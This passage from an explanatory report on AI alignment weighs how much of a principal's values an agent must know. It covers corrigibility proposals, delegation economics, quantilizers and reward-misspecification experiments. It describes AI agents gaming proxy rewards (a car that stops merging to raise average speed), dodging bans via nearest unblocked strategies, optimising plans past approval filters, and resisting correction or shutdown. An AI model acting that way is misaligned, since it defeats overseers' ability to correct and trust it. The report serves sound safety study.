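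Yudkowsky worried less about an advanced system mispredicting its user than about it predicting them correctly. If the agent searches for proposals that the user would approve, it may find one that would kill the user but that they would approve by mistake. Better prediction wouldn't help, because the agent predicted the approval correctly. Christiano agreed that his filter might fail if the agent optimised its plans to get past it, but thought that an agent with a sensible design should never do this.

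In the same Arbital discussion, Yudkowsky offered an alternative rule: the agent should keep its impact low and report any large effects it still expected, so that the user could check them. If told to make a burrito, it would do so even if it had no idea what people would think about the long-term effects of AI burrito-making on society. It would avoid some harmless effects and ask some pointless questions, but nobody would have to trust its judgement about what is harmful. Yudkowsky thought it more likely than not that a Sovereign would be much harder to build than such an agent. He also warned that a naive version of the rule could lead the agent to remake the universe to minimise its own impact.

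Christiano didn't see how to state such a rule without predicting what the user would call harm, or how they would want the agent to avoid it. In another Arbital comment, he said he preferred to have the agent learn about side effects from people's judgements. If users reject plans for painting all the cars pink when those plans have huge side effects, the agent can learn that such effects count against a plan. He called it an empirical question which of these lessons would be hard to learn. Yudkowsky answered that the evidence might not arrive in time. A simple system may appear to have learned a concept perfectly because its tests resemble its training, while the cases that matter most remain untested.

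Both proposals require much less than a full account of the principal's values, so the dispute is mainly about which partial account is easier to give an agent. The robot that left alone every carpet and door it was unsure about until it had permission was following a small version of Yudkowsky's proposal. It could do this because its programmers had already described the office as a short list of features. Outside such an office, any action changes countless things, and the agent needs some way to tell which changes are large.

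### Whether impact depends on values

Yudkowsky proposed a test in which an AI must put two strawberries, identical down to the level of cells, on a plate without killing everyone as a side effect. Some people hope to build a system that can do such tasks safely and to add human values later. Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, argues that the values have to come first, because "dangerous" and "large" have no useful meaning without them.

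Suppose the agent notices that its work has slightly unbalanced the Earth, which will shift the orbits of the planets within a billion years. Killing every human to restore the balance would displace far less mass, but nobody would want the agent to do that. People hardly care about some enormous effects, such as chaotic changes in the weather, but care intensely about some that are physically tiny. If the agent builds swarms of microscopic robots to copy the strawberry, it must also decide afterwards who may use them.

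One critic objected that people leave the weather to luck because they can't control it, not because they are indifferent to it. Suppose an agent could foresee that running a fan for a few minutes would make an apple fall off a table, but only by steering a hurricane. The agent would be making a decision about the hurricane if it switched on the fan, but a person who did the same would not. Armstrong replied that people would still be mostly indifferent to changes that preserve the general pattern, such as the same weather arriving six days later.

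The hurricane example is a good reason to expect that more capable agents will need to consider more values, even if they find no new plans, because better prediction turns accidents into consequences that the agent knowingly chooses. But those values need not be new or subtle. The hurricane matters because it could kill people and destroy their homes, and even a very rough model of the principal's values would include those harms.

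Rohin Shah, who also works on AI safety, accepted that impact isn't independent of values but called this a weak conclusion, because any superintelligent system will contain some information about human values, as did GPT-3, a language model from 2020. Shah rejected the further claim that designers must build in all of those values. He would have the system do what a well-motivated person would do in a similar job, which takes some knowledge of values but not answers to exotic philosophical questions.

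Armstrong tested this with the example of an agent whose actions will determine which of two AI designs people deploy, when both designs would lead the world into unfamiliar situations. Shah's agent would describe the two possibilities truthfully and ask which one the person prefers. If it predicted that the order of its questions would affect the answer, it would ask how the person wants to be asked. If that didn't settle the matter, it could choose at random or take an average. If there were no time to ask, it would make its best guess. Shah expects that cases where a very competent AI fails for lack of human values will usually be unlikely, solvable by asking, or not very important.

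Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, gave a more cautious version. In his example, Alice tells her assistant to help as much as possible but to avoid anything she would regard as catastrophic, and adds that doing nothing is always fine. The assistant can watch her, ask questions and act only when several kinds of evidence all indicate that an action is acceptable. Byrnes thinks this is feasible, and that distilling Alice's preferences into a formula and then maximising it would be far harder, and far more dangerous if anything went wrong.

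Armstrong replied that an agent able to judge which trade-offs are acceptable in making a cup of tea would already know so much about human preferences that little would remain to learn. Byrnes disagreed because he separates how much an agent learns from how hard it is to make the agent care. An AI could learn prevailing norms by watching many videos. More complicated norms would require more videos, but making the agent want to follow them would be no harder. If he is right, a larger value model doesn't necessarily mean more work for designers or principals. Agents could pick up the values that people in general share with little extra effort as they learn more about the world, though they would still have to learn Alice's peculiarities from her.

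Another participant objected that an agent that searches for any plan that passes such tests will find some that violate something nobody wrote down. Christiano conceded that his filter has this weakness.

### Persuasion, lock-in and threats

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about philosophy and AI, challenged Shah with cases where asking the principal may not be enough. In one, a friend sends you a new moral argument that bears on a decision you're about to make. Your AI suspects that a hostile AI has taken control of the friend and is trying to manipulate you. Shah's agent would explain the danger and follow your decision. Dai thinks that unless the agent can tell honest philosophy from philosophy designed to persuade, cautious people will have to cut themselves off from discussion and everyone else will be open to manipulation. Shah hoped that agents could tell the difference, or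 at least supply persuasive counterarguments. Dai answered that people can also fall for bad counterarguments.

In another case, a user asks for help becoming more faithful to a religion or cause. Shah saw no great harm in a few people locking in their values, perhaps after a warning. Dai expected the practice to spread, because members of many groups gain status by showing loyalty and others copy them to keep up.

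Dai also imagined AIs that merge to cooperate better, by combining their principals' preferences into a single formula. People who couldn't state their preferences as a formula would be left out, and might fall behind economically or militarily. Competition would then create a need for a full value model even if no task required one. Shah replied that AIs could cooperate in other ways. For example, people could receive points in proportion to their resources and spend them to influence particular choices.

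Finally, someone might threaten to create vast numbers of simulated people who suffer unless you hand over most of your resources. Shah hoped that laws would prevent this, and added governance to his list of reasons not to worry. Dai pointed out that such laws would have to cover what people run on private computers. Governments had also failed to take much easier steps during the COVID pandemic, such as stockpiling good respirators and mailing them to everyone.

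Shah then clarified that his original claim covered only failures caused by not knowing what the principal wants. His examples were an AI that injects someone with heroin because it predicts that they will then want more, and an AI that guesses its user wants to stay on Earth and takes irreversible steps that prevent them from ever leaving. A threat is different because the victim knows that they don't want the simulated suffering, but doesn't know how to respond without either giving in or encouraging more threats.

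Dai answered that uncertainty about values makes people easier to threaten. Someone sure that happiness can outweigh suffering could refuse the demand and use the resources to create more than enough happy people to make up for the threatened suffering. Shah agreed that full knowledge of human values could prevent some significant risks that an agent's good intentions would not.

Shah and Dai still disagreed greatly about how much these problems matter. Shah estimated that AI systems that aren't trying to do what people want are about 100 times as likely to cause an existential catastrophe as AI persuasion is, though he called his numbers very fake. Dai thought they were one to five times as likely.

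Most of Dai's cases are stronger as objections to relying on questions than as arguments for a larger value model. Someone who is undecided about a moral argument has no settled preference for an agent to record. The agent would need to know which kinds of influence the person would welcome, which is a preference about how they form opinions rather than a longer list of opinions.

### Corrigibility as the target

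A corrigible agent accepts correction, including being switched off. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* gives the example of an AI that decides to turn the universe into paperclips, asks people whether they want that, and changes its strategy when everyone objects. An agent with a fixed goal has a reason to resist correction, because changing its goal would stop it from achieving the original one.

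In *Corrigibility*, Christiano (2017) uses the term broadly for agents that help people stay informed, correct mistakes and remain in control. He argues that an agent doesn't need a very accurate model of a person to predict that they want it to turn off when they press the off button, or that they don't want it to lie. He also thinks it is easier to judge whether a plan misleads someone than to invent the plan. He therefore expects failures of this kind to become less likely as agents become more capable.

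Christiano also thinks the agent's initial knowledge of its principal's preferences need not be exact. An agent that knows them only approximately can still know that the principal would want the approximation improved, and so will help improve it. He compares such systems to someone walking along the bottom of a ravine, where small missteps lead back to the path. He contrasts them with an agent that accepts correction only because it believes it shares its principal's long-term goals. That agent has a reason to resist correction as soon as the two sets of goals diverge slightly.

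If this is right, a small model of the principal's values could still be enough as the agent becomes more capable, as long as the model includes the principal's preference for staying in control and the agent acts on it. Critics doubt that agents will acquire that preference so easily. Yudkowsky warned that a system might seem corrigible while it is less intelligent than people, then behave in extreme ways when it reconsiders the same principle once it is more intelligent. Christiano expects corrigibility to shape how the agent reasons rather than be a principle it reasons about, but he grants that an agent that has learned corrigibility could still fail in unfamiliar situations.

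Max Harms accepts that agents that are nearly corrigible tend to become more so, but he doesn't expect corrigibility to emerge from training an agent to satisfy people's immediate preferences. He proposes making corrigibility the agent's only goal, because an agent that also wants to cure cancer, for example, has a reason to resist anyone who might stop it from doing so. Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, also gives the agent a task, but ranks it below four other objectives: deferring to people, keeping their access to the off switch, telling the truth and having little impact. Each objective outweighs all those below it, and the reward for the task is bounded. He proves that an agent with these priorities is corrigible in a formal game about an off switch. The first four objectives don't depend on what a particular principal wants done, so they would be the same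 for an agent that books travel and one that does chemistry. Armstrong's objection would still apply to the measure of impact that Nayebi's design relies on.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith defends a similar target in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* He wants developers to build AI systems that follow instructions and refuse opportunities to go rogue, such as deceiving people or escaping their control. He is responding to the argument that AI systems will have motives too alien to be safe. As he describes it, training leaves systems with a mix of strange drives, and superintelligent systems then take over the world and optimise it for those drives, with results people would find almost worthless. Carlsmith accepts that optimising slightly wrong long-term goals extremely hard would be disastrous, but he doesn't want developers to give systems long-term goals of their own.

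He thinks this leaves more room for error because a refusal concerns an action, not the whole future that follows from it. An image classifier can be reliable enough for practical use even if it recognises cats in a strange way and makes mistakes no person would make. Similarly, an agent's reasons for refusing to deceive its user could be quite unlike a person's, as long as it refuses whenever it actually has the opportunity.

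Carlsmith is most confident about systems of intermediate capability, which he hopes will help make their successors safe. He admits that an agent with some long-term goals could look for a harmful plan that its prohibitions do not cover. Its refusals might also fail in the first unfamiliar situation where they matter, and strange motives make such failures harder to predict. He says that relying on strange motives to restrain systems smarter than people "seems extremely dangerous", and that anyone who has to do so should move quickly to something better. His argument therefore supports a small value model over a limited range of capability, and does not settle what happens beyond that range.

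### Noticing what matters

Asking helps only when the agent realises that it should ask. Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* says that an agent can consult its user if an ambiguous situation arises "and is successfully identified as ambiguous". In the example of the trip across town, the agent that left out privacy didn't see anything it needed to ask about.

An agent needs to know less to notice the problem than to solve it. To decide to ask about the data offer, it needs to know only that the offer involves giving personal data to a stranger and that some people strongly object to that. It doesn't need to know how much the principal values privacy and time. The agent can therefore manage with less precise knowledge, but it still needs to know about roughly as many attributes.

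The agent can draw much of that list from general knowledge about people. For most principals, selling a location history might be a minor nuisance, but for someone hiding from a violent former partner, it could be fatal. An agent that has never heard of the partner can still know that some people are in this situation and ask before selling. Christiano's 1% threshold would cover this case, but not preferences so unusual that nothing in the agent's experience suggests them.

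A very low threshold also creates a difficulty, as Dai argued in another exchange with Shah about avoiding drastic, irreversible actions until human values become clearer. No action can literally be undone, so "reversible" must mean that people can get back what they care about. An agent that is slightly unsure about human values can avoid actions that would be drastic under any plausible version of them, but if it is very unsure, almost every action could count as drastic. On one extreme view, only preventing suffering matters, and every dollar not spent on stopping the colonisation of space might be an irreversible loss. The agent must know enough about human values to dismiss possibilities like this if it is to keep the number of questions manageable.

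An agent that searches more widely also needs to be better at noticing harmful plans, because it will find more of them. Suppose an agent finds some plans that score well because they sacrifice something the principal cares about, and its filter independently misses each one with a probability of 1%. If these plans outscore the harmless ones and the agent takes the highest-scoring plan that gets through, it will take a harmful plan whenever the filter misses at least one. The chance of this is about 10% with 10 harmful plans and 63% with 100, and it is almost certain with 1,000.

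That calculation assumes that the filter misses each harmful plan independently of the others. If all 1,000 plans involve selling personal data, a filter that recognises such sales will catch every one. The problem also shrinks if the agent plans as a conscientious person would and uses the filter only as a final check, because few harmful plans will then reach the filter.

### Judging the answer

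When an agent asks, the principal has to understand what they are approving, which is harder for changes to an electricity grid's software than for a taxi ride. Christiano has written that agents which follow their users' short-term preferences have only as much foresight as those users, and that the users would need to be roughly the intellectual peers of their machines. He hopes that people will become more capable by working closely with AI. The agent would not take an action until they understood how it served their goals. This protects the principal from plans they can't assess, but it gives up some of the benefit of an agent that can find such plans.

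An agent can explain its plans, but it also chooses the explanation. Arbital's list of unsolved problems includes how to have an AI explain itself without optimising its words for their effect on the listener. Byrnes suggested that, instead of wording a question itself, the agent could press a button that sends people a record of its internal state. They would examine the record with interpretability tools and adjust the agent's motives themselves. The agent's goals then couldn't slant the question, but the method would depend on how well people could read the record.

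Even an agent that sincerely tries to help may damage the human judgement it relies on. Dai worries that such agents could give people power or novel choices faster than their moral thinking can develop. An agent looking for ways to improve someone's life could also come across options or arguments that appeal to that person for bad reasons, such as a much more addictive game. The person would answer the agent's questions honestly, and the agent would follow the answers. Christiano agrees that this is a real problem but treats it as separate from the problem of making AI systems try to do what people want, since new technology can change people's values in unwelcome ways even without AI.

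The agent must also be able to wait for an answer. Byrnes's assistant does nothing when every option looks questionable, so he would not use it for work where inaction is dangerous, such as driving a car or running an electricity grid. An agent that does such work needs to know in advance what its principal would want in an emergency.

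## Models of delegation and restrained search

Economists have modeled principals who limit an agent's choices instead of explaining what they want. This work began in the 1970s with Bengt Holmström. In his model, a principal hands a decision to an agent who is better informed but has slightly different aims. The principal can't pay for good results or check the agent's reasons, and can only choose in advance which decisions to allow.

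Suppose a company lets a manager set a budget on a scale from 0 to 1. Only the manager knows the right figure, and as far as the company can tell, it is equally likely to be anywhere on the scale. The manager always wants to spend 0.2 more than the right figure. The company's loss is the square of the gap between the actual budget and the right one.

| Rule | What the manager does | Average loss |
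|---|---|---|
| Full discretion | Always overspends by 0.2 | 0.040 |
| Budget fixed at 0.5 | Cannot use what they know | 0.083 |
| Cap at 0.8 | Overspends by 0.2 until the cap stops them | 0.029 |

Under the cap, the manager still overspends by 0.2 whenever the right budget is below 0.6, at a loss of 0.04 each time. When the right budget is above 0.6, the manager spends 0.8, which is the average right budget in those cases, and the loss averages only 0.013.

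Ball and Gao (2023), in *Benefiting from Bias*, credit Holmström with proving that a cap of this kind is the best rule in such a case. They also give a general condition for setting the cap, which is that it should equal the decision the principal would choose knowing only that the cap is binding. A more biased manager should get a lower cap. With a bias of 0.4 the best cap is 0.6, and with a bias of 0.5 the company may as well fix the budget itself.

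To set the cap, the company needs to know roughly how biased the manager is and how widely the right budget varies. Its estimate of the bias can be somewhat wrong, since the average loss is about 0.032 with a cap at 0.7 and about 0.031 with a cap at 0.9, both lower than under full discretion. The manager doesn't need to learn anything about the company's aims.

Restricting an agent's decisions can also discourage it from learning. In Ball and Gao's own model, the agent starts out uninformed and must make an effort to find the right decision, which it has little reason to do if the permitted decisions are all similar. The best rule may then forbid the decision the agent would make without learning anything, to make staying uninformed less attractive. This matters for an AI system only if learning has a downside under the system's goal.

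Holmström's model leaves out the main worry about capable agents, that they will come up with something unexpected. In the model, the principal and the agent both know every possible budget, and the agent has no clever way around a limit on a single number.

### Options the principal cannot see

*A Model of Delegated Project Choice* (Armstrong and Vickers, 2010) studies a principal who can judge the project an agent proposes but doesn't know what else the agent could have proposed. The 2008 working version starts with the example of mergers. A firm with several possible mergers will propose the most profitable one that the regulator would approve. A regulator who approves every merger with a positive total benefit may therefore get a mediocre one when a stricter rule might have led the firm to propose a better one. But if the mediocre merger was the only one available, the stricter rule would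 block it and its benefit would be lost.

In this made-up example, the best rule for the principal depends on how many projects the agent finds. Half of all projects are flashy, worth 10 to the agent and 1 to the principal. The other half are solid, worth 3 to the agent and 5 to the principal. Of the projects it finds, the agent picks its favourite among those the principal permits. The table gives the principal's average payoff.

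| Projects found | Both kinds permitted | Only solid ones permitted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 2.50 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 3.75 |
| 5 | 1.13 | 4.84 |

A wider search makes the principal worse off under the lax rule, because the agent is more likely to find a flashy project, but better off under the strict rule. The principal should permit both kinds of project when the agent finds one project and ban flashy ones when it finds more, even though a flashy project is better than nothing.

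Armstrong and Vickers prove that this holds much more generally. Whenever the agent sometimes has a choice, the best rule forbids some projects that the principal would like. The principal loses almost nothing by forbidding a project that is barely worth having, and forbidding it may lead the agent to choose a much better one. The rule should be strictest about the projects the agent likes most. They also prove that if the agent gains an additional, independent source of projects, the principal should permit a smaller fraction of them.

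This last result depends on some conditions on how the number of projects varies, and Armstrong and Vickers describe an exception. If an agent usually finds nothing and occasionally finds two projects, the rule matters only when there are two, so it should be strict. If the agent then gets one more project every time, it usually has exactly one, and the principal should relax the rule to avoid losing it. In the example above, if the agent originally found two projects a tenth of the time, then with the extra project, permitting both kinds would earn 2.85 on average, while permitting only solid ones would earn 2.69.

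So a principal facing a more capable agent will usually want a tighter rule, but a tighter rule need not contain more information. "Solid projects only" works as well for a thousand projects as for two, and the agent needs to know nothing about the principal's values beyond the rule. The delegation model assumes that the principal can tell what any proposed project is worth to them, even one nobody has thought of before. If an agent's plans become too complicated for the principal to judge, the rule no longer works.

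*Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search* (2018) uses prophet inequalities to limit how much a principal can lose by delegating a search instead of doing it personally with the same effort. These inequalities concern a gambler who is offered prizes one at a time and must take or refuse each on the spot. If the prizes are independent and never negative, a gambler who takes the first one worth at least half the expected value of the best will earn at least that amount on average. The proof works whichever prize that meets this cutoff the gambler ends up with. A principal who permits only projects that meet the same cutoff therefore gets, on average, at least half of what a perfect search would bring, whatever the agent's own tastes, provided the agent always proposes a permitted project if it finds one.

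### Paying for results

In Carroll's *Robustness and Linear Contracts* (2015), the principal sees the agent's output but can't inspect its plan. The principal knows some of the things the agent can do but has no idea what else might be possible. Carroll judges each contract by its worst result across everything the agent might be able to do.

Suppose the contract pays the agent a third of the output, and the agent could earn an average of 400 after costs from an action that the principal knows about. The agent will take another action only if it earns at least as much after costs. The principal keeps twice what the agent is paid, so the principal gets at least 800 on average. Discovering more actions can't lower this guarantee, because the agent can still take the known one.

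A bonus can fail badly under the same conditions. Suppose the known action costs the agent 100 and produces 1,500, and the contract pays a bonus of 500 once output reaches 500. The agent then finds a free way to produce exactly 500. It earns 500 instead of 400, and the principal gets nothing. Under the one-third contract, the free option would earn the agent only 167, so the agent would ignore it.

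A linear contract pays the agent a fixed share of output, and Carroll proves that no contract guarantees the principal more than the best linear one. In this example the best share is about 26%, which guarantees the principal about 825. *Randomization and the Robustness of Linear Contracts* extends the result to a principal who picks the contract at random. Randomizing can raise the guarantee, sometimes enormously, but the contracts the principal picks from should still be linear.

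The guarantee means the principal doesn't have to foresee the agent's actions, but "output" has to include everything the principal cares about. A travel agent paid a share of the money it saves would still sell the principal's location history. Holmström and Paul Milgrom have a related result on jobs that are only partly measurable. A school that pays teachers by test scores will get more test preparation and less of the teaching that tests don't capture, so it may do better to pay a fixed salary. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) draw on this result to suggest that AI designers should sometimes leave an easily measured outcome out of the reward because they can't reward other important outcomes.

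Carroll's contract also works by motivating someone who bears the costs of their own effort. A program with no such costs behaves the same whether its goal is a third of the output or all of it, so the theorem doesn't remove the need to measure its output properly.

### What law and custom fill in

Most contracts between people leave a great deal unsaid. A promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas for $200 doesn't mention hurricanes or rotten peas. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield list the reasons economists give for such gaps: people can't think of everything, drafting takes effort, courts can't verify some facts, and the parties sometimes leave a gap on purpose, expecting to settle it when they know more. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that the objectives people write for AI systems have gaps for much the same reasons, and call the resulting errors "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

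Their main example is a robot that learns to carry boxes across an empty room. When someone later puts a vase in its path, it knocks the vase over, because its reward depends only on carrying boxes. A human worker whose contract mentions only boxes would walk around the vase. The worker knows they might have to pay for the damage, lose the job or get a bad reputation, and would probably also feel ashamed. Law and custom have in effect added a term to the contract.

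Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want AI systems that can predict which actions the people around them would condemn, and that count that condemnation against an action. They think programming in a particular community's norms is as hopeless as writing a complete contract. For example, breaking a vase while moving boxes might be fine if the boxes hold equipment for trauma patients, and terrible if the patients believe that the vase is sacred.

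If this worked, a principal would have to explain much less. The agent would still need to know a lot about values, but most of that knowledge would be public, so the agent could learn it once and use it for everyone. The agent would also have to act on that knowledge, which Yudkowsky treats as a separate problem.

Legal scholars have since extended the comparison. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) compares an AI system's handling of incomplete objectives to implied authority, an agent's legal power to do what a job requires without being told each step. It also points out that computer science has paid little attention to loyalty and to the other people an agent deals with, which are both central to the law of agency. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) suggests training systems on legal reasoning so that they interpret vague instructions by the methods courts use. It also suggests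 testing how well they obey the law in different places and lines of work.

Human contracts also have enforcement behind them, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield admit that fines and lost business are hard to apply to a machine. They hope to build in something like guilt instead. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), however, regards it as unproven that developers can make advanced systems reliably put the law first. Legal systems detect and punish violations because they don't assume that everyone will comply, and the paper recommends the same approach for AI.

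An agent could comply perfectly with law and custom and still act against its principal's values. Law and custom reflect what people generally accept, so selling a location history might be legal and common even though this principal would hate it. They also develop slowly, through disputes about things people have already done, so custom may not cover a new plan. A more capable agent is likely to find such plans more often.

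### Sampling from ordinary plans

An agent can stay closer to familiar behavior by choosing from the things people already do. Jessica Taylor proposed a design called a quantilizer, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where she worked, announced in *New paper* (2015). A quantilizer starts with a base distribution of plans, for example weighted by how likely a person would be to choose each one. It ranks the plans by its own goal, keeps the top fraction q (the best 1% if q is 0.01) and picks one of those at random.

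This limits the damage from anything the goal leaves out. Keeping only a fraction q of the distribution makes each surviving plan at most 1/q times as likely as before, so the expected damage from any harm, whether or not the goal mentions it, can rise by at most the same factor. The table applies this bound to a harm that 1 in 10,000 ordinary plans would cause.

| q | Chance of the harm, at most |
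|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 0.1% |
| 0.01 | 1% |
| 0.001 | 10% |
| 0.0001 | 100% |

An agent told to make money on the stock market might find that the most profitable strategy would crash it. An ordinary maximiser would always choose that strategy if nobody had told it that crashes are bad. If 1 in 10,000 ordinary trading plans would cause a crash, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would cause one at most 1% of the time, even if nobody had mentioned crashes. Taylor also proved that no strategy that keeps expected harm this low achieves more of the stated goal.

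This bound is the best formal evidence that a fixed value model can be enough for an agent that gets better at predicting results. It depends only on q and the base distribution, so the limit on harm is the same for good and poor forecasters choosing from the same plans. Goldilocks' Law also favours optimising less hard, but it gives no comparable limit. The bound is much less informative about an agent that widens its own search. If the base distribution includes plans that the agent invented, it no longer represents ordinary behaviour, and its rate of harm may be much higher.

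Ordinary behaviour isn't always harmless either. If 1 in 50 ordinary plans causes some pollution that the goal ignores, the bound at q = 0.01 is 200%, so it gives no protection. *When to use quantilization* bases the method on the assumption that people may forget to mention some possible failures but shouldn't leave out mistakes they often make themselves. That seems reasonable for a failure like crashing a market, but less so for harms people cause so routinely that they have stopped noticing them.

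Even a 1% risk of disaster is far too high, and over 100 independent decisions it grows to 63%, compared with about 1% for someone acting normally. MIRI acknowledges in its announcement that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to sequences of decisions and gives an efficient algorithm.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) raises practical doubts about where a trustworthy base distribution would come from and how anyone would choose q. Lowering q appears to improve performance but increase the risk, possibly until a sudden failure. A quantilizer also has no particular reason to pass its restraint on to agents it builds. MIRI has replied to a similar worry that a quantilizer will rarely hand its work to a maximiser if doing so would be bizarre under the base distribution. But in some lines of work, handing a problem to an optimiser is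 ordinary.

The bound also limits how often a quantilizer chooses unusually good plans. If only one ordinary plan in a million would cure a disease, a quantilizer with q at 0.01 will choose that plan with a probability of at most 1 in 10,000, even if it can predict exactly what the plan would do.

### Getting around a limit

A designer could instead leave the search alone and forbid bad results. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* gives the standard objection, which is that each ban works until the AI's options widen again. In its example, an AI whose goal is human happiness starts by telling jokes and taking out the rubbish. As it learns more, it plans to give people heroin, so the programmers add a penalty for that. It switches to cocaine, and after the programmers ban a longer list of drugs, it starts designing a new one. Once they ban all forced drugging by the AI, it plans to build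 another machine to do it, then to pay people to do it, then to run advertisements for heroin.

As in the smile story, each ban leaves the agent's goal unchanged, so the agent moves to a similar plan that scores almost as well. Arbital compares this to companies that respond to a new law by barely complying with it. In the example of the trip across town, an agent forbidden to sell the principal's location history might lease it instead.

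Arbital says the problem should recur when the agent searches for whatever scores best, the domain is too rich for anyone to list all the neighbouring plans, and the agent's goal does not fully capture what people value there. In noughts and crosses, a designer can ban the centre square and know that no other square will serve as a substitute. The cap on the manager's budget is safe for the same reason. A rule that permits only solid projects is safe because it refers directly to what the principal gains. Bans are easiest to get around when they describe harm by its outward features, such as the name of a drug.

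In a comment beneath the article, Christiano agreed that a system which maximises a goal with a list of exceptions "looks totally doomed". He took this as a reason to expect sensible developers not to build one. Yudkowsky suspected that their real disagreement was about whether advanced agents will search for the best-scoring option in a rich domain. He expected even systems designed around human approval to end up doing this.

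Arbital recommends listing the kinds of plan an agent may use instead of those it may not. For the trip across town, a list of only buses and paid taxis would exclude the data offer and every variation on it. Somebody would have to judge the listed plans, but without having to imagine the rest. However, the list would also exclude the colleague's lift, which was the best option.

Yudkowsky, in *Limited AGI*, goes further by proposing to give a task-directed system only the physical and intellectual powers that its task requires. On this view, not running a dangerous search is safer than running it and relying on getting a good answer. One example of such a limited system is the behaviourist genie, which would barely model human minds.

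He also names two obstacles. The first is that more power helps with almost any task, so an agent has a reason to acquire it, and designers would have to counter that tendency in many places. The second is that general intelligence may not divide neatly by subject. A system that can think about cars probably has no separate module for planes that designers could weaken. Limiting what a system can access, as everyday software already does with permissions, is simpler than limiting what it can think about. In either case, someone has to decide which powers are dangerous, and Armstrong argued that "dangerous" has no useful meaning without values.

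### The price of restriction

In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2025) work out how much a principal gives up by limiting an AI that might be either helpful or hostile. The principal is a designer who chooses which details about patients to show the AI. The AI reports how those details relate to the need for a treatment, and the designer treats everyone who, based on the report, is more likely than not to benefit. Treating someone who needs it is worth 1, and treating someone who doesn't is worth −1. The designer knows what share of patients need the treatment, so the AI can lie only in ways consistent with that figure.

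Suppose 25% of patients need a treatment. Without the AI, the designer would treat nobody and score 0. If the designer reveals a detail that singles out 1% of patients, a hostile AI can at worst give that 1% a useless treatment, and a helpful AI can at best get them treated correctly. A detail that singles out 25% raises both figures to 25%. Reducing the possible harm therefore reduces the possible benefit by the same amount.

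The tradeoff is worse when the share of patients who need treatment is closer to half. If 40% need it, a detail that splits patients into groups of 40% and 60% could let a helpful AI identify exactly the patients who need it, for a score of 0.4. But a hostile AI could report that two-thirds of the larger group need treatment when none of them do. This fits the known total, since two-thirds of 60% is 40%, so the designer would treat the whole larger group and score −0.6.

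The designer can control the risk here without knowing anything about the AI's goals or explaining any values to it. They need to know only how bad each of the two kinds of mistake is and how many people the AI can affect. This is a strong argument for limits, but few tasks can be divided into separate cases as easily as treating patients can. For example, a single change to an electricity grid's software can affect everyone.

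In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) compare delegating every decision with delegating only a particular kind. They prove, under some technical assumptions, that a principal should prefer an agent's choice in every possible decision only if learning the agent's beliefs and goals would lead the principal to adopt the agent's ranking of the options. Few real agents meet that standard, but delegating a narrower set of decisions can require much less. Suppose an agent always knows whether it will rain but is so cautious that it never puts the chance above 60% or below 40%. Someone who has no idea whether it will rain should let the agent decide whether to accept any single bet on rain, even though they would sometimes disagree with its choice if they knew its beliefs.

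Herrmann and colleagues also show that a principal can lose by limiting an agent's reach, meaning the decisions it has access to. In their example, Alice and Bob have the same beliefs and values, and each will face one box at random and decide whether to open it. Alice's three boxes have average values of 2, 0 and a negative number, so she would leave the last one closed and expects about 0.67. Bob could face any of those three or two others, worth 2.5 and 5 on average, so he expects 1.90. Alice would do better to send Bob in her place even if he kept 1 for himself each time. If she restricted him to her own boxes, she would gain nothing by sending him. But Herrmann and colleagues add that greater reach can make things much worse if the additional boxes are bad and Bob doesn't share her values.

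## Experiments with stronger agents and wider options

Whether extra options help or hurt a principal depends on what agents do with them. Experimenters can study this by giving the same flawed goal to increasingly capable agents. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) did this in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* using reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns to earn more of a numerical reward. They trained each agent on a proxy reward, then scored it on a true reward that was not used in training. They define an agent's optimisation power as the range of policies it can effectively search, which is close to what this report means by an option set.

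Their agents worked in four simulated settings. In a traffic simulator, they controlled a few cars among many that followed a model of human driving, either where a slip road joins a highway or where four lanes narrow to one. In a COVID simulator based on data from Austin, Texas, the agent could raise, lower or keep the level of social distancing each day, on a five-stage scale. In a diabetes simulator, the agent chose an insulin dose every five minutes for a patient with type 1 diabetes. The last setting was the Atari game *Riverraid*, where the agent flew a plane over a river and shot at enemies.

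The researchers wrote nine flawed rewards for these settings. Some had the right attributes but the wrong weights. Others used the wrong attribute to stand for what people wanted, and one measured the right thing in too small an area. For each reward, they trained neural networks of many sizes, the largest 100 to 10,000 times as big as the smallest.

| Setting | Flaw in the reward | Kind of flaw | Did larger networks do worse? |
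|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | Weights | No |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Weights | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Average speed in place of journey time | Attribute | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Area | Yes, suddenly |
| COVID | Too small a penalty for illness | Weights | No |
| COVID | No political cost | Attribute | Yes, suddenly |
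| *Riverraid* | Too little weight on smooth movement | Weights | No |
| *Riverraid* | Extra penalty for shooting | Attribute | No |
| Glucose | Health risk in place of cost | Attribute | Yes, with no sudden shift |

Larger networks did worse by the true reward in five of the nine cases. This happened in one of the four cases where the error was in the weights and in four of the five with other errors. Researchers chose the nine cases themselves, so the results can't establish a general rate, but the pattern fits the theorems on omitted attributes, in which the worst losses come from things the objective doesn't measure.

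### The car that stopped merging

In the slip-road experiment, the goal was short journeys, but the proxy rewarded high average speed. Smaller networks let their car merge, which slowed the highway traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped the car before it could merge, which can raise the average. If, hypothetically, ten highway cars and one merging car all travel at 9 metres per second, the average is 9. If the merging car stops and the others speed up to 10, the average rises to about 9.1, even though the stopped car never finishes its journey.

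This change came abruptly at a certain network size, and the true reward dropped with it. Pan and colleagues found four such shifts and warn that extrapolating the trend from smaller networks isn't enough to predict them. Yudkowsky didn't say in his essay on wishes whether the need for more values rises gradually or jumps, but in these four cases a reward that had been good enough suddenly stopped being so.

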